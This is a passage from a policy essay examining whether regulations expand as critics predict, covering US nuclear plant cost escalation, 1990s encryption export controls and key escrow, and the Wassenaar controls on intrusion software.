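The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did limit spending under ALARA, the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable." In 1975 it valued each person-rem of avoided exposure, a unit that adds up the doses received by everyone affected, at $1,000. This gave plant owners a basis for refusing equipment that cost more than the dose reduction was worth. ALARA can also explain only part of the rise in plant costs, because it concerns radiation from normal operation, whereas most rules on emergency cooling, earthquakes and fire exist to prevent accidents.

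Changes during construction probably did more damage. A company could get a construction permit based on a preliminary design and apply later for a licence to operate, and the NRC could add requirements in the meantime. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, checking for air leaks with a candle, set fire to cables that controlled safety equipment. The NRC tightened its fire rules, and owners had to protect or reroute cables in plants that were already running or half built. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to another round of changes.

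The physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, estimated in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant, apart from inflation. He wrote that between the early and late 1970s new requirements had increased the steel in a plant of a given output by 41%, the concrete by 27%, the piping by 50% and the electrical cable by 36%. On his figures, a typical large plant cost $170 million in the early 1970s and $1.7 billion in 1983, while consumer prices rose by a factor of 2.2. The real cost therefore rose about 4.5-fold, and by his estimate regulation caused nearly all of the increase.

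Later research found more mixed evidence. Eash-Gates, Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues (2020) broke American nuclear construction costs down by component in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*. More than half of the increase from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. These categories can't fully separate regulation from poor management, since a site where engineers keep revising the plans also needs more supervisors.

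*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose much more slowly in several countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell. So rising costs were not inherent in the technology, but this doesn't prove that the American regulator was at fault. American costs may also have risen because dozens of utilities ordered their own variations on a reactor, while France had one national utility building standard designs in series.

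Several other causes contributed at the same time. American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis. Utilities that no longer needed the power eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, many of them before the Three Mile Island accident. Banks' benchmark lending rate passed 20% in 1980, which was ruinous for a company that had borrowed billions for a plant that could not yet sell electricity. High interest also made every delay more expensive, whether a new rule or a builder's mistake had caused it. Mistakes were common, and in 1981 the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California found that its engineers had used the wrong drawings for some of the earthquake supports.

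The two newest reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, even though they were built under a licensing system, introduced in 1989, that settles most of the design before construction starts. Critics of regulation can reply that it led to 35 years without new projects, during which the industry forgot how to build reactors, but that is a much less direct effect.

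Regulation therefore probably made American reactors much more expensive, but nobody has reliably isolated its share. It is unclear whether the rules outgrew their purpose. Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst critical of the industry, argued in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that as the number of reactors grew, regulators had to make each one safer to keep the total risk of an accident from rising. The accidents at Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island had also exposed real weaknesses. Critics selected this case because they already knew how it ended, so we can't use it to estimate how often rules grow.

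Some people who want to slow AI development draw the opposite lesson from the same history. The United States almost stopped building reactors for a generation, yet the rest of its economy kept growing and the country did not become a police state. On that reading, the rules grew as predicted but did not lead to the predicted dystopia. The ALARA standard may not be permanent either. In May 2025, about fifty years after the NRC adopted it, President Trump ordered the agency to reconsider it.

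### What the mechanisms need

Each of these mechanisms depends on conditions that may or may not hold for a particular rule, and each should leave some trace.

| Mechanism | What it needs | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper next step | A register, equipment or legal power that officials can reuse, and enough people who had objected only to the cost | Officials using it for a second purpose |
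| Evasion | Widespread rule-breaking, and voters who dislike that more than they dislike the rule | New restrictions that supporters defend as closing loopholes |
| Changed attitudes | A complicated subject, few firm opinions and trust in lawmakers | Advocates or judges citing the first rule as a reason for the next |
| Shifted power | Fewer opponents, or new groups that profit from the rule | Former objectors leaving the field, or beneficiaries lobbying for more |
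| Small steps | Changes that each affect few people | A series of minor amendments with little protest |
| Vague wording | An official or court with a reason to read it broadly | Enforcement against cases the drafters meant to leave out |

The conditions can also keep a rule from growing. A rule that burdens a rich and expanding industry creates opponents faster than it removes them, and a change that makes headlines gives people a chance to resist. Volokh adds that a firm constitutional right can stop a slide and also make modest rules easier to pass, since moderates no longer have to fear where they will lead. He recommended studying cases in which a slide looked plausible but never happened. If registers, vague definitions and inattentive voters are just as common around rules that stayed small, they can explain a slide afterwards but can't be used to predict one.

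## Encryption export controls and whether bad rules are reversed

Encryption in the 1990s is the kind of case Volokh wanted people to study, because a slide into stricter rules looked plausible and then didn't happen. The American government already controlled exports of encryption and had designed a system for keeping copies of users' keys. In 1997 the director of the FBI asked Congress to make such a system compulsory, but by early 2000 officials had dropped the system and most of the controls. The case gives partial support both to critics of regulation, who can point to the overreach, and to supporters, who can point to the government correcting itself. The important questions are how long the correction took and what people lost while they waited.

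### Software as a weapon

Until the end of 1996, the State Department, advised by the NSA, licensed most encryption exports under the Arms Export Control Act, which governs weapons sales abroad. As Grimmett explains, courts could not review a decision to classify a product as a weapon, and officials did not have to consider whether foreigners could already buy the same product elsewhere. Firms sometimes could not find out why officials had ruled against them, because the reasons were secret.

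Companies could export ordinary software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is a string of ones and zeros, and an attacker can find it by trying every possible string. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and each extra bit doubles the number. Rubinstein (1997), in *Prepared Statement of Ira Rubinstein*, testified for Microsoft and other software companies that the limit dated from 1992. He said the government had promised then to raise it regularly as computers improved, but had not done so. Two months before he testified, a student at Berkeley had broken a 40-bit message in three and a half hours. At the same speed, a 56-bit key would have taken 26 years and a 128-bit key trillions of times the age of the universe.

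If an American discussed controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, or showed it to them, the law also treated this as an export, now known as a deemed export. A lecturer with foreign students in the room might need a licence. It was also unclear how the rules applied to the internet. The National Academies found no formal document that settled whether the export happened when someone uploaded a program or when a foreigner downloaded it. The closest guidance was a 1994 State Department letter, which did not bind the department and seemed to allow an upload if the file sat in a directory whose name changed every few minutes.

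Firms responded by staying well within the rules, so any prediction of over-compliance was correct. One large software company told the Academies' committee that it hesitated to build products out of separate modules, because an official might decide that foreigners could swap in stronger encryption. Another wanted to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Officials told it that approval would be a "rubber-stamp", but it was still waiting more than a year later.

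Diffie and Landau describe how the controls also weakened products used in the United States. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a version with strong encryption in shops and offered a 40-bit version online. Far more Americans used the online version because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption as the default, and buyers in the United States had to replace it themselves to get stronger encryption.

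For years, an American who took a laptop with encryption software on a business trip abroad needed a temporary arms export licence. Nobody was defending this requirement, and officials promised to fix it in February 1994, but the rule removing it did not appear until February 1996. Everyone involved, including senior officials, agreed that the delay was far too long.

### Code in a book and code on a disk

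In 1994 an engineer named Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier, along with a disk of the code printed in it. The department said he could export the book but not the disk, because the disk was a "defense article". It reasoned that the disk would make it easier for foreigners to hide their messages, since they wouldn't have to type in the code.

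In March 1998 the software company Network Associates announced that a Swiss company had rebuilt PGP, Philip Zimmermann's email encryption program, from code printed in a book. Network Associates by then owned Zimmermann's firm and could legally export the book, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. *The Encryption Scramble* (Morgan, 1999) gives the code's length as 6,000 pages. The export rule made extra work for the Swiss company but did not keep it from getting the program.

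Karn sued and lost in March 1996, when a judge in Washington treated the danger of exporting encryption as a foreign policy question for the president. Karn applied again after the Commerce Department took over the controls, and the department refused him in November 1997. At the start of 2001, seven years after his first request, the court was still preparing to hear evidence on whether the disk and the book really differed.

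Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, noticed that the government allowed exports of hash functions, which check whether data has changed, but restricted encryption. He thought this was silly and wrote a short program, Snuffle, that turned a hash function into encryption. According to Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, he spent several years asking permission to publish it before he sued in February 1995, with support from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

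Marilyn Patel, the judge in Bernstein's case, ruled in 1996 that source code (a program as its author writes it) is speech. She held that the arms rules were a "prior restraint" because they required people to get official permission before speaking. In 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's replacement rules, and in May 1999 an appeal court agreed with her by two votes to one. The department could refuse a licence if an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy, a standard the court called "little better than no constraint at all".

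The victory lasted less than five months. In September 1999 the court withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and in January 2000 it sent the case back to be reconsidered under new export rules. The Commerce Department reportedly told Bernstein in February 2000 that he could post his code, five years after he sued.

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and law in Ohio and wanted to put some small encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a textbook chapter with encryption code in it, but would need licences for the programs. He sued and lost in 1998, when a judge called source code "inherently functional". An appeal court reversed that decision in April 2000, holding that code is protected speech, and sent the case back for a judge to consider the new export rules.

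Zimmermann never sued. US Customs began investigating him in 1993 because PGP had spread abroad, although he said he had shared it only with Americans. In 1996 prosecutors announced that they would not charge him. According to Jarvis and Martin, he had hurried to finish PGP because Joe Biden, then a senator, had proposed that the government should be able to recover the plain text of messages. Fear of a future restriction therefore led him to release strong encryption sooner, which made a restriction harder to enforce.

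In these cases, the prediction that officials would apply arms law to a student's short program or a law teacher's website came true. The prediction that programmers would go to prison for publishing code did not, since prosecutors charged none of the four. But Zimmermann spent about three years under investigation. After suing, Bernstein waited five years for word that he could post his code, and Junger waited more than three for the rules to loosen.

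### The Clipper chip and the spare key

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two government agencies would each hold part of a copy of every chip's key, and police with a court order could obtain both parts. The government would use the chip in its own phones and hoped companies would put it in theirs, but they refused, mainly because the government would hold the keys.

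In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw that let people use the chip while shutting the government out. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, call this the "final death blow". It did end the chip, but officials kept pursuing key escrow for several more years. They proposed new versions in which private companies would hold the keys, and renamed the idea "key recovery", on the grounds that people who lose their keys would want a spare. From the end of 1996, they let firms export 56-bit encryption for two years if the firms promised to build key recovery into their products, with progress checks every six months.

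Civil liberties groups reasonably feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory at home, though the administration always said that Americans could use whatever encryption they liked. In a classified 1992 report, the FBI had argued for banning encryption that the police could not decrypt in real time. In September 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told a Senate subcommittee that he wanted the law to require key recovery in every encryption product made in or imported into the United States. Congress and the industry then learned that the administration had drafted legislation on domestic use, and the House Intelligence Committee approved an amendment close to Freeh's position.

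Vice President Al Gore replied that Freeh had given only the FBI's view. In March 1998 Gore wrote that he wanted cooperation rather than domestic controls, and over the next two years the administration abandoned key recovery as a condition of export. The predicted compulsory escrow was averted after the administration changed the rule. The prediction was a growth claim with unusually good evidence, since a congressional committee had voted for the step it described.

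The broader fear that the government would find a way into private encryption came true by other means. In 2013 *The New York Times* reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had deliberately weakened an international standard for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. Jarvis and Martin point out that RSA, whose chief executive had led the campaign against key escrow, made the weakened method the default in one of its products.

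### Who got the controls lifted

The government loosened the export rules in steps.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 1996 | Travellers can carry encryption for their own use without a licence |
| December 1996 | The Commerce Department takes over; firms that promise key recovery can export 56-bit products for two years |
| December 1998 | Firms can export 56-bit products without that promise, and stronger ones to banks, health bodies and online merchants in 46 countries |
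| January 2000 | Firms can export any key length to non-government buyers after a technical review, except in seven countries; source code that is public and free of royalties escapes the restrictions |
| October 2000 | Most of the remaining limits go for 23 countries, including EU members, even for sales to their governments |

The 40-bit limit lasted more than four years before the government eased it, and about six years for firms that would not promise key recovery. The relaxation that ended the dispute came after about eight years. The steps in between tended to come late. The government announced free export of 56-bit products in September 1998, two months after an Electronic Frontier Foundation group showed that it could break a 56-bit key for less than $250,000.

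Jarvis and Martin studied why key escrow failed. They asked 55 people for interviews in 2020 and 2021 and spoke to eleven, including former officials, industry lobbyists and campaigners. Most of them gave the main credit to industry, which argued that foreign customers would never buy products if the US government held a key to them. William Reinsch, who ran the export controls at the Commerce Department, said everyone knew that "it wouldn't work if the companies didn't want to make it work".

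Foreign governments strengthened industry's argument. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission opposed it. But nobody tested the claim about foreign customers very thoroughly. Stewart Baker, a former NSA lawyer, thought companies could have sold a version in Turkey with the keys held there, and added that no one would have relied on the NSA for a market study.

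The witnesses disagreed about whether the courts influenced the policy. Bruce McConnell, who helped run the White House's encryption policy, said that briefings to senior officials never mentioned the lawsuits as relevant to key escrow. Richard George of the NSA thought the rulings had brought the policy "to its knees". McConnell was closer to the decision, and when the administration gave up on escrow, only trial judges had ruled against the controls. One was Patel, and Jarvis and Martin report that another gave Junger a preliminary order against the arms rules in late 1996. I still think the courts may have contributed to the later relaxation of the controls. The administration announced it four months after Bernstein's appeal victory, and the final rule of January 2000 freed published source code, which an earlier draft had not done. That change removed most of what Bernstein was suing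 about.

Congress added pressure but passed no law. By 1999 a bill to free encryption exports had 258 sponsors in the House, a majority, but five committees produced conflicting versions, two of which would have kept strict controls. Every relaxation came from the executive branch, so a later president could have reversed it. Privacy groups asked for a law to prevent this but did not get one.

Reversal was also easier because the controls burdened a rich and growing industry. Baker said that "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins", and that privacy groups alone are much weaker. Bernstein and Junger got most of what they wanted partly because Microsoft wanted something similar. The case therefore gives little reason to expect the reversal of rules that mainly burden students, hobbyists or small laboratories.

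While the United States was loosening its own controls, it pushed for tighter ones abroad. In December 1998 it persuaded the other 32 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of arms and sensitive technology, to limit exports of mass-market encryption software to 64-bit keys. Members had previously been able to export such software at any strength. By 2000, a 1992 prediction that the American rules would expand would have been wrong about the United States but partly right about the other members.

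### Loss forecasts that nobody could check

The industry's favourite figure, $60 billion, came from the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of 13 large companies including IBM and AT&T. In December 1995 the group estimated that this would be American firms' "potential annual revenue exposure" in 2000, meaning all the sales that export controls might affect, whether or not the firms would actually lose them.

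Later accounts soon dropped the qualification and presented the top of a range of sales at risk as a forecast of lost sales. *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (DRG, 1996), a post to a mailing list, reproduced a newspaper brief which said that companies would lose up to 30% of $200 billion in computer sales. Rubinstein told Congress in 1997 that, by one estimate, losses would reach $60 billion a year by 2000. In October 1999 Morgan reported software makers' warning that the rules could cost $60 billion and 200,000 well-paid jobs "by next year".

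Other estimates from the same years show how much depended on what people counted.

| Source of the estimate | Amount | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Survey that the Software Publishers Association cited in 1995 | $160 million | Known losses in 1993 |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | $6–9 billion | Revenue then at risk |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | $30–60 billion, plus $3–6 billion for encryption products | Possible yearly exposure in 2000 |
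| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | $35–95 billion | Losses across the economy, 1998–2002 |

The National Academies could not estimate the market affected by the controls to within a factor of 100. A word processor may include encryption, but people buy it to write documents, so it is unclear whether a lost sale should be counted at the program's full price. A foreign customer who chooses a local supplier may want better encryption or a lower price, and seldom says which. Some customers never approached an American firm.

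The predicted losses of $60 billion and 200,000 jobs cannot be tested, because both predictions depended on the old rules lasting through 2000, and the Commerce Department replaced those rules on 14 January of that year. The losses should not be scored as averted, because that would imply that losses of about that size would otherwise have happened.

For the same reason, most of the Economic Strategy Institute's forecast cannot be tested. The Washington research group published it in April 1998 and assumed the policy would stay in force. The forecast included lost sales of encryption products, slower growth in industries that rely on encryption, and savings that businesses would miss by avoiding the internet. Its figure for 1999 was $2.8 billion to $9.8 billion, according to *Three Simple Steps Toward a Sound Encryption Policy*, a paper from the free-market campaign group FreedomWorks. That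 is 8% to 10% of the five-year total. Unless the institute expected 1998 to be much worse than 1999, at least four-fifths of the predicted loss fell in years when the old rules no longer applied.

The 1999 five-year forecast could have been checked with a study like those Harrington and colleagues collected. Kehl and colleagues still used it in 2015 as evidence that the controls had hurt American business, without comparing it with any later measurement. This forecast cannot be tested either, because the necessary records are lacking.

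*Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (McCullagh, 1998), a news item forwarded to a mailing list, reports that the institute also put the loss at $140 billion if the government added key escrow. The item gives the Congressional Budget Office's estimate that compulsory escrow would cost consumers $200 million to $2 billion a year. That is at most $10 billion over five years, compared with the roughly $45 billion that escrow added to the institute's estimate. The government never required escrow, so it is not possible to tell which estimate was closer.

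In the year to September 1999, the Commerce Department approved 1,517 applications to export encryption, worth about $3.7 billion, and refused 20, worth about $13 million, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). The approvals make it hard to believe Morgan's claim that nobody outside the United States was buying American encryption. The refusals understate the losses, because they leave out customers who went elsewhere, firms that never applied and products that companies weakened in advance. The $13 million is therefore only a minimum, and it is thousands of times smaller than $60 billion.

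Even accurate figures for lost sales would have overstated the damage to the country, because American programmers who don't work on exports usually work on something else. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* measures the economic cost as the lost benefit from trade, which is usually a fraction of the lost sales, and gives estimates of $500 million to $14 billion for all American export controls.

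A more modest prediction, that foreign firms would supply the strong encryption American firms could not freely export, came true. A British company sold a 128-bit version of the most popular web server software, and firms in at least six countries sold add-ons that raised American browsers from 40 bits to 128. By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 800 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. Quality varied, and the National Academies had earlier found a British product that accepted a one-character key. American firms still held about 70% of the world software market in the late 1990s, so foreign competitors had taken only a niche.

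### What the police and spies predicted

Officials also made predictions. The FBI's 1992 report warned that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary" for criminals. The prediction that police would encounter messages they couldn't read came true, but slowly. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI and supported the Clipper chip, later said that the bureau was not having much trouble with encryption at the time. The conflict became serious after 2014, when Apple and Google began encrypting phones by default. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple unlock a terrorist's iPhone, then dropped the case after someone else reportedly found a way in.

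The larger claim, that this would seriously damage public safety, cannot be tested, because the FBI's report gave no rate of unsolved crimes that anyone could check and much of the evidence is secret. Intelligence agencies also found other ways to get information. Under PRISM, a programme Snowden revealed, the NSA collected emails and other data from large internet companies, and this contributed to more than 77,000 intelligence reports. Baker still says that the NSA was right and that the worst consequences are only beginning to appear. He may be correct, but he has a record to defend, as do the campaigners on the other side.

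### What the controls left behind

In March 2015, fifteen years after the rules were relaxed, researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. To satisfy the old rules, programmers had built two grades of encryption into the software that secures web connections, and many had never removed the weaker "export" grade. When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the website agree on an encryption method. An attacker between them could alter the browser's opening message to request the export grade. A website that still offered it would return a 512-bit key for RSA, a widely used public-key method, and faulty browsers accepted the key even though they had not requested it. Attackers break RSA by factoring a large number instead of trying every key, so a 512-bit key is much weaker than its length suggests, and by 2015 they could break one in hours. They could then read passwords as people typed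 them in.

The flaw affected Android and Apple devices connecting to at least hundreds of thousands of websites. In May 2015 researchers described Logjam, which used a weakness in the connection protocol itself to force a similar downgrade. Kehl and colleagues call both flaws a direct result of splitting products into domestic and export grades. That is a fair account of how the flaws originated, but software companies also had fifteen years to delete the old code. Kehl and colleagues describe what an attacker could do but give no example of a theft.

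The National Academies warned in 1996 that attackers would look for the weakest point in a network, and that export controls would put weak points abroad. The warning came true, though not quite as predicted, because weak points also appeared in the United States and remained after the controls ended. None of the loss forecasts included this harm, and repealing the controls could not undo it because repeal did not change the software people had already installed.

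The controls never ended completely. The January 2000 rule kept the technical review for new products, reports on many exports, licences for sales to most foreign governments and a ban on sales to seven countries. The Commerce Department has since reduced these requirements. Since an amendment in March 2021, people who publish source code using standard encryption methods no longer have to notify the government, and makers of most mass-market products no longer file a yearly report. Companies must still submit some products for review before exporting them, including certain network equipment, and need licences to sell some of these to foreign governments outside a list of favoured countries. Exports to embargoed countries remain restricted. The control list still covers encryption with keys longer than 56 bits, or longer than 512 bits for RSA, so the rules still apply to almost every phone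 and web browser, though exceptions allow most of them to be exported.

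## Rules on hacking tools and whether warnings prevent what they predict

American software firms spent years fighting encryption rules that the government was already enforcing. Critics who object while a rule is still a draft, by contrast, can sometimes get it rewritten. On one possible reading of their record, overreach warnings are often right about the draft, and the predicted harm doesn't appear because officials listened. If so, the absence of harm doesn't show that the critics were wrong.

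Any critic whose prediction failed can claim that officials heeded the warning and changed the rule. Checking this requires the rule's wording before and after the change, the officials' reasons for it, and a place where the old wording stayed in force. All three are available for the international controls on hacking tools.

### What the exporting states agreed

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which the United States had persuaded to limit encryption exports in 1998, had 41 member states in 2013. Members agree by consensus on a list of sensitive goods, and each then requires export licences under its own law. According to Hinck's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018), the Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. In 2013 Britain and France negotiated the addition of such tools to the list.

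The members define "intrusion software" as software built or adapted to hide from monitoring tools or get past a computer's protective measures. It must also extract or alter data, or change how a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

They controlled the systems and programs specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with this software, as well as the "technology", or technical know-how, for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because anyone with an infected phone might then have broken the law by crossing a border. Experts involved in the negotiations told Just Security, a website on security law, that the aim was to restrict commercial spying systems such as FinFisher, and that researchers could keep sharing malicious code.

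The part about know-how caused most of the problems. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes an exploit, which is short code that uses the flaw to make a computer do something it should refuse. The exploit shows the program's maker exactly what to fix. But it usually defeats a protective measure and runs instructions supplied from outside, so it fits the definition, and an explanation of how to write it could count as controlled technology. Published research was exempt, but careful researchers keep a flaw secret until the maker has fixed it, so emailing the details to a maker abroad might require a licence.

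The control on delivery tools raised a similar problem for penetration testing, in which a company pays experts to attack its own network. Ten months before the United States proposed its own version of the rules, Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014) warned in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items"* that the wording put security research at risk.

The campaign group Privacy International, which had wanted controls on surveillance exports, was less worried. In *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, it argued that Britain was unlikely to have ignored the effect on an industry it was spending £860 million to promote. That was a reasonable guess about the negotiators' intentions, but American officials later admitted that they had misjudged their own text.

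### The American draft and its critics

The Commerce Department normally puts Wassenaar changes straight into law. This time its export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, had begun to worry about the know-how clause, so it published a draft and asked for comments. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a licence for covered exports to every country except Canada. The Bureau stated that the controls applied to penetration-testing products and unpublished research on vulnerabilities. Officials would presume against licensing anything with "zero-day" capabilities, the ability to exploit flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The Bureau expected to soften the rule's effect by issuing broad licences, but said it did not know what that effect would be.

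The Bureau asked companies how many more licences they would need. Martin and Willis (2015) wrote on Google's blog that the company would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, because the rule could cover emails, bug-tracking systems and even some conversations between colleagues. Symantec, a security company, estimated at least 1,000, compared with fewer than a dozen at the time. Both firms had an interest in giving a high number, and Google's depended on a disputed reading of the rule. The Bureau said that information about a vulnerability and its causes would be exempt, while Google thought the rule would sometimes cover it.

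In *Wassenaar* (2017), the record of a January 2016 hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, Iain Mulholland of the software company VMware described a flaw that a researcher in Poland had reported. The researcher's employer was in the Netherlands, VMware's response team was in the United States and Canada, and the engineers who fixed the flaw were in India. Mulholland counted four licences for exchanges between countries, plus several for showing the details to foreign colleagues inside the United States.

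The Bureau received almost 300 comments, nearly all hostile, and 125 members of Congress signed a letter of concern to the president's national security adviser. At the hearing, a senior State Department official said the draft had "missed the mark". Ann Ganzer, who led the American delegation to Wassenaar, said many of the industry's comments were right. She had thought the 2013 text covered only purpose-built spying systems. She added that with the information she now had, "clearly we would have negotiated differently", according to Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016).

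Before agreeing to the text, the government consulted industry through Commerce's volunteer advisory committees, which raised no objection. Symantec's witness said that, as far as she knew, no cybersecurity company sat on those committees, and that the committees had seen different wording from what the states adopted. The officials' private assurance that the control was narrow was therefore also a prediction, and it proved wrong.

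### From withdrawal to a narrower rule

Commerce withdrew the draft. Rewriting American law alone would not have been enough, because the Polish researcher would still have needed permission from his own government. In March 2016 the Commerce Secretary wrote that the United States would try to remove the intrusion controls from the international list. The other members refused even narrower wording that December, but a year later they accepted three changes:

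- The control on software and equipment now covers tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software, where the old text covered anything specially designed to operate or communicate with it.
- The control on know-how no longer applies to people who share it to report a flaw or respond to an attack.
- Programs that only deliver basic software updates are exempt.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) brought this text into American law and took effect in March 2022. It also created an exception that lets companies export the controlled tools to most places without a licence. The exception does not cover embargoed countries, many foreign governments, or cases where the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a computer without its owner's permission.

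The Bureau estimated that the whole country would file 170 extra licence applications a year, about a sixth of what Symantec had expected to file alone under the draft. The Bureau reached that number by adding 120 shipments from existing trade records to a guess of 50 for the new categories. Its cost estimate of $2,520 a year assumes that an application takes 29.6 minutes, which covers only the time spent on the form. Symantec had said that preparing an application took six months on average, including everything a company must do before it can file.

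### The states that did not wait

By January 2016, 31 members had put the 2013 text into their own laws, and the EU had listed intrusion software since 2015. The State Department told the hearing that most members had applied the control for over a year "without apparent controversy".

In the summer of 2015 Grant Willcox, a student at Northumbria University in England, published a dissertation on ways to bypass a Microsoft security program, but left out several pages describing exploits. The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015) reports that he blamed both the Wassenaar controls and his university's ethics board, so we can't tell which mattered more. European law exempts information in the public domain, so publishing the whole dissertation may have been legal. The British government issued guidance that year, but according to iTnews' *Infosec pros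 hit back over new UK software export controls* it was not binding and advised exporters to consult a lawyer, so it was little help to an undergraduate.

The other case was Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in Tokyo in which researchers win prizes for breaking into phones. Hewlett-Packard (HP) was due to run it in November 2015 but pulled out. SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement* quotes HP as saying that obtaining import and export licences in real time was too complex, and reports that the company had spent more than $1 million researching the rules. In *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, the organiser, Ruiu (2015), called it "the first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording. He said the contest would go on without HP and began looking for other sponsors.

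The contest returned to Tokyo in November 2017, a month before the states changed the text. *Welcome to Mobile Pwn2Own 2017* (Childs, 2017) called it the largest mobile edition yet, with over $500,000 in prizes. Such a contest was evidently possible under the old wording, so HP may have been overcautious. But by then Trend Micro, which is listed on the Tokyo stock exchange, owned the contest (Trend Micro, 2017), and it may have found Japanese licensing easier than HP, an American firm, did.

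### What Europe can show about America

Mulholland, VMware's witness, predicted that researchers would stop reporting flaws, or sell them on the underground market, if they had to apply for licences. Yet he also testified that VMware had worked with several small European research groups to fix critical flaws over the previous twelve months. European controls were in force for most of that time. The reports had not stopped, perhaps because the researchers had obtained licences, decided that they didn't need them, or never heard of the rule.

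This is decent evidence that the 2013 text, as European governments applied it in the first year, did not shut down ordinary bug reporting. It is weaker evidence about the American draft, which was stricter than the international text required. The Commerce Department had removed the usual exemption for commercially available software and offered no exception for security research.

Mulholland also distrusted the comparison because the other 31 countries "don't have particularly vibrant industries" to injure. Microsoft's witness said that 81% of the world's security companies were American. This difference between the industries explains why a rule could do more damage in the United States, but not why a researcher in Poland would keep reporting flaws.

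Lenient licensing may also explain the lack of reported problems. Italy granted a licence to Hacking Team, one of the companies whose products had prompted the control, and leaked emails showed that its software had gone to Ethiopia and Sudan. A government that licenses a company the control was aimed at is unlikely to pursue students. The State Department's phrase also describes only what officials had heard, and a student who deletes a chapter because of the rules rarely tells them. Counts of licences, refusals and investigations in the 31 states would be better evidence than either side's testimony.

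### How to tell a heeded warning from a false alarm

Four questions help to separate the two.

1. Did officials change the passage that critics had complained about, after they complained?
2. Did officials give the complaint as their reason?
3. Would they have applied the old passage as the critics feared?
4. Would applying it that way have done the harm that the critics predicted?

If the answers to the first two questions are yes, officials heeded the warning, but it may still have been wrong, because a government can also give way to groundless fears. Israel, which adopts Wassenaar's lists without being a member, proposed a more rigorous definition of intrusion software in early 2016 and cut back its licence requirements a few months later. From those events we can answer only the first question.

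The American case offers stronger evidence that criticism changed the government's plans. The Bureau wrote in its 2021 rule that "based on these comments" the United States gave up amending its draft and went back to negotiate. Agencies can write such things out of politeness, but the Bureau also spent two years seeking the agreement of 40 other governments. On the third question, critics didn't have to guess how officials would read the rule, because the draft listed penetration-testing products and unpublished research. The fourth question is much harder, and the answer differs from one prediction to another.

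| Prediction | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google would need thousands of licences; Symantec at least 1,000 | Averted after the rule was changed | Commerce never adopted the draft, and officials accepted that it was too broad |
| The controls would put security research at risk (Bratus and colleagues) | Came true on a small scale | HP withdrew, and Willcox cut his dissertation, though partly for another reason |
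| Foreign researchers would stop reporting flaws to VMware | Did not come true in Europe in 2015 | European groups kept reporting under the 2013 text |
| Billions of people would become less secure (Martin and Willis) | Cannot be tested | Google named no measure of security, and the draft never took effect |
| The 2013 text was narrow (US officials) | Did not come true | The same officials withdrew the assurance |

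The critics were right that the draft required licences for much of the work involved in holding hacking contests and fixing bugs, so their whole campaign was not a false alarm just because hackers and companies still do these things. They were less clearly right about how much harm the draft would do. The only evidence from this episode that it would have crippled cybersecurity is two small cases and some company estimates.

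Critics also raised objections that officials did not accept. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* reported that the wording was still broad and potentially harmful after the 2017 changes. According to the Federal Register (2022), the Bureau received only 12 comments on its 2021 rule. One company warned that exporters would have to check whether researchers worked for a foreign government before talking to them, which would discourage cooperation across borders. The Bureau agreed that some checks would be necessary and kept the requirement. So if researchers have kept cooperating since then, it is not because officials removed the requirement.

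## The GDPR and whether harm comes from penalties or from caution

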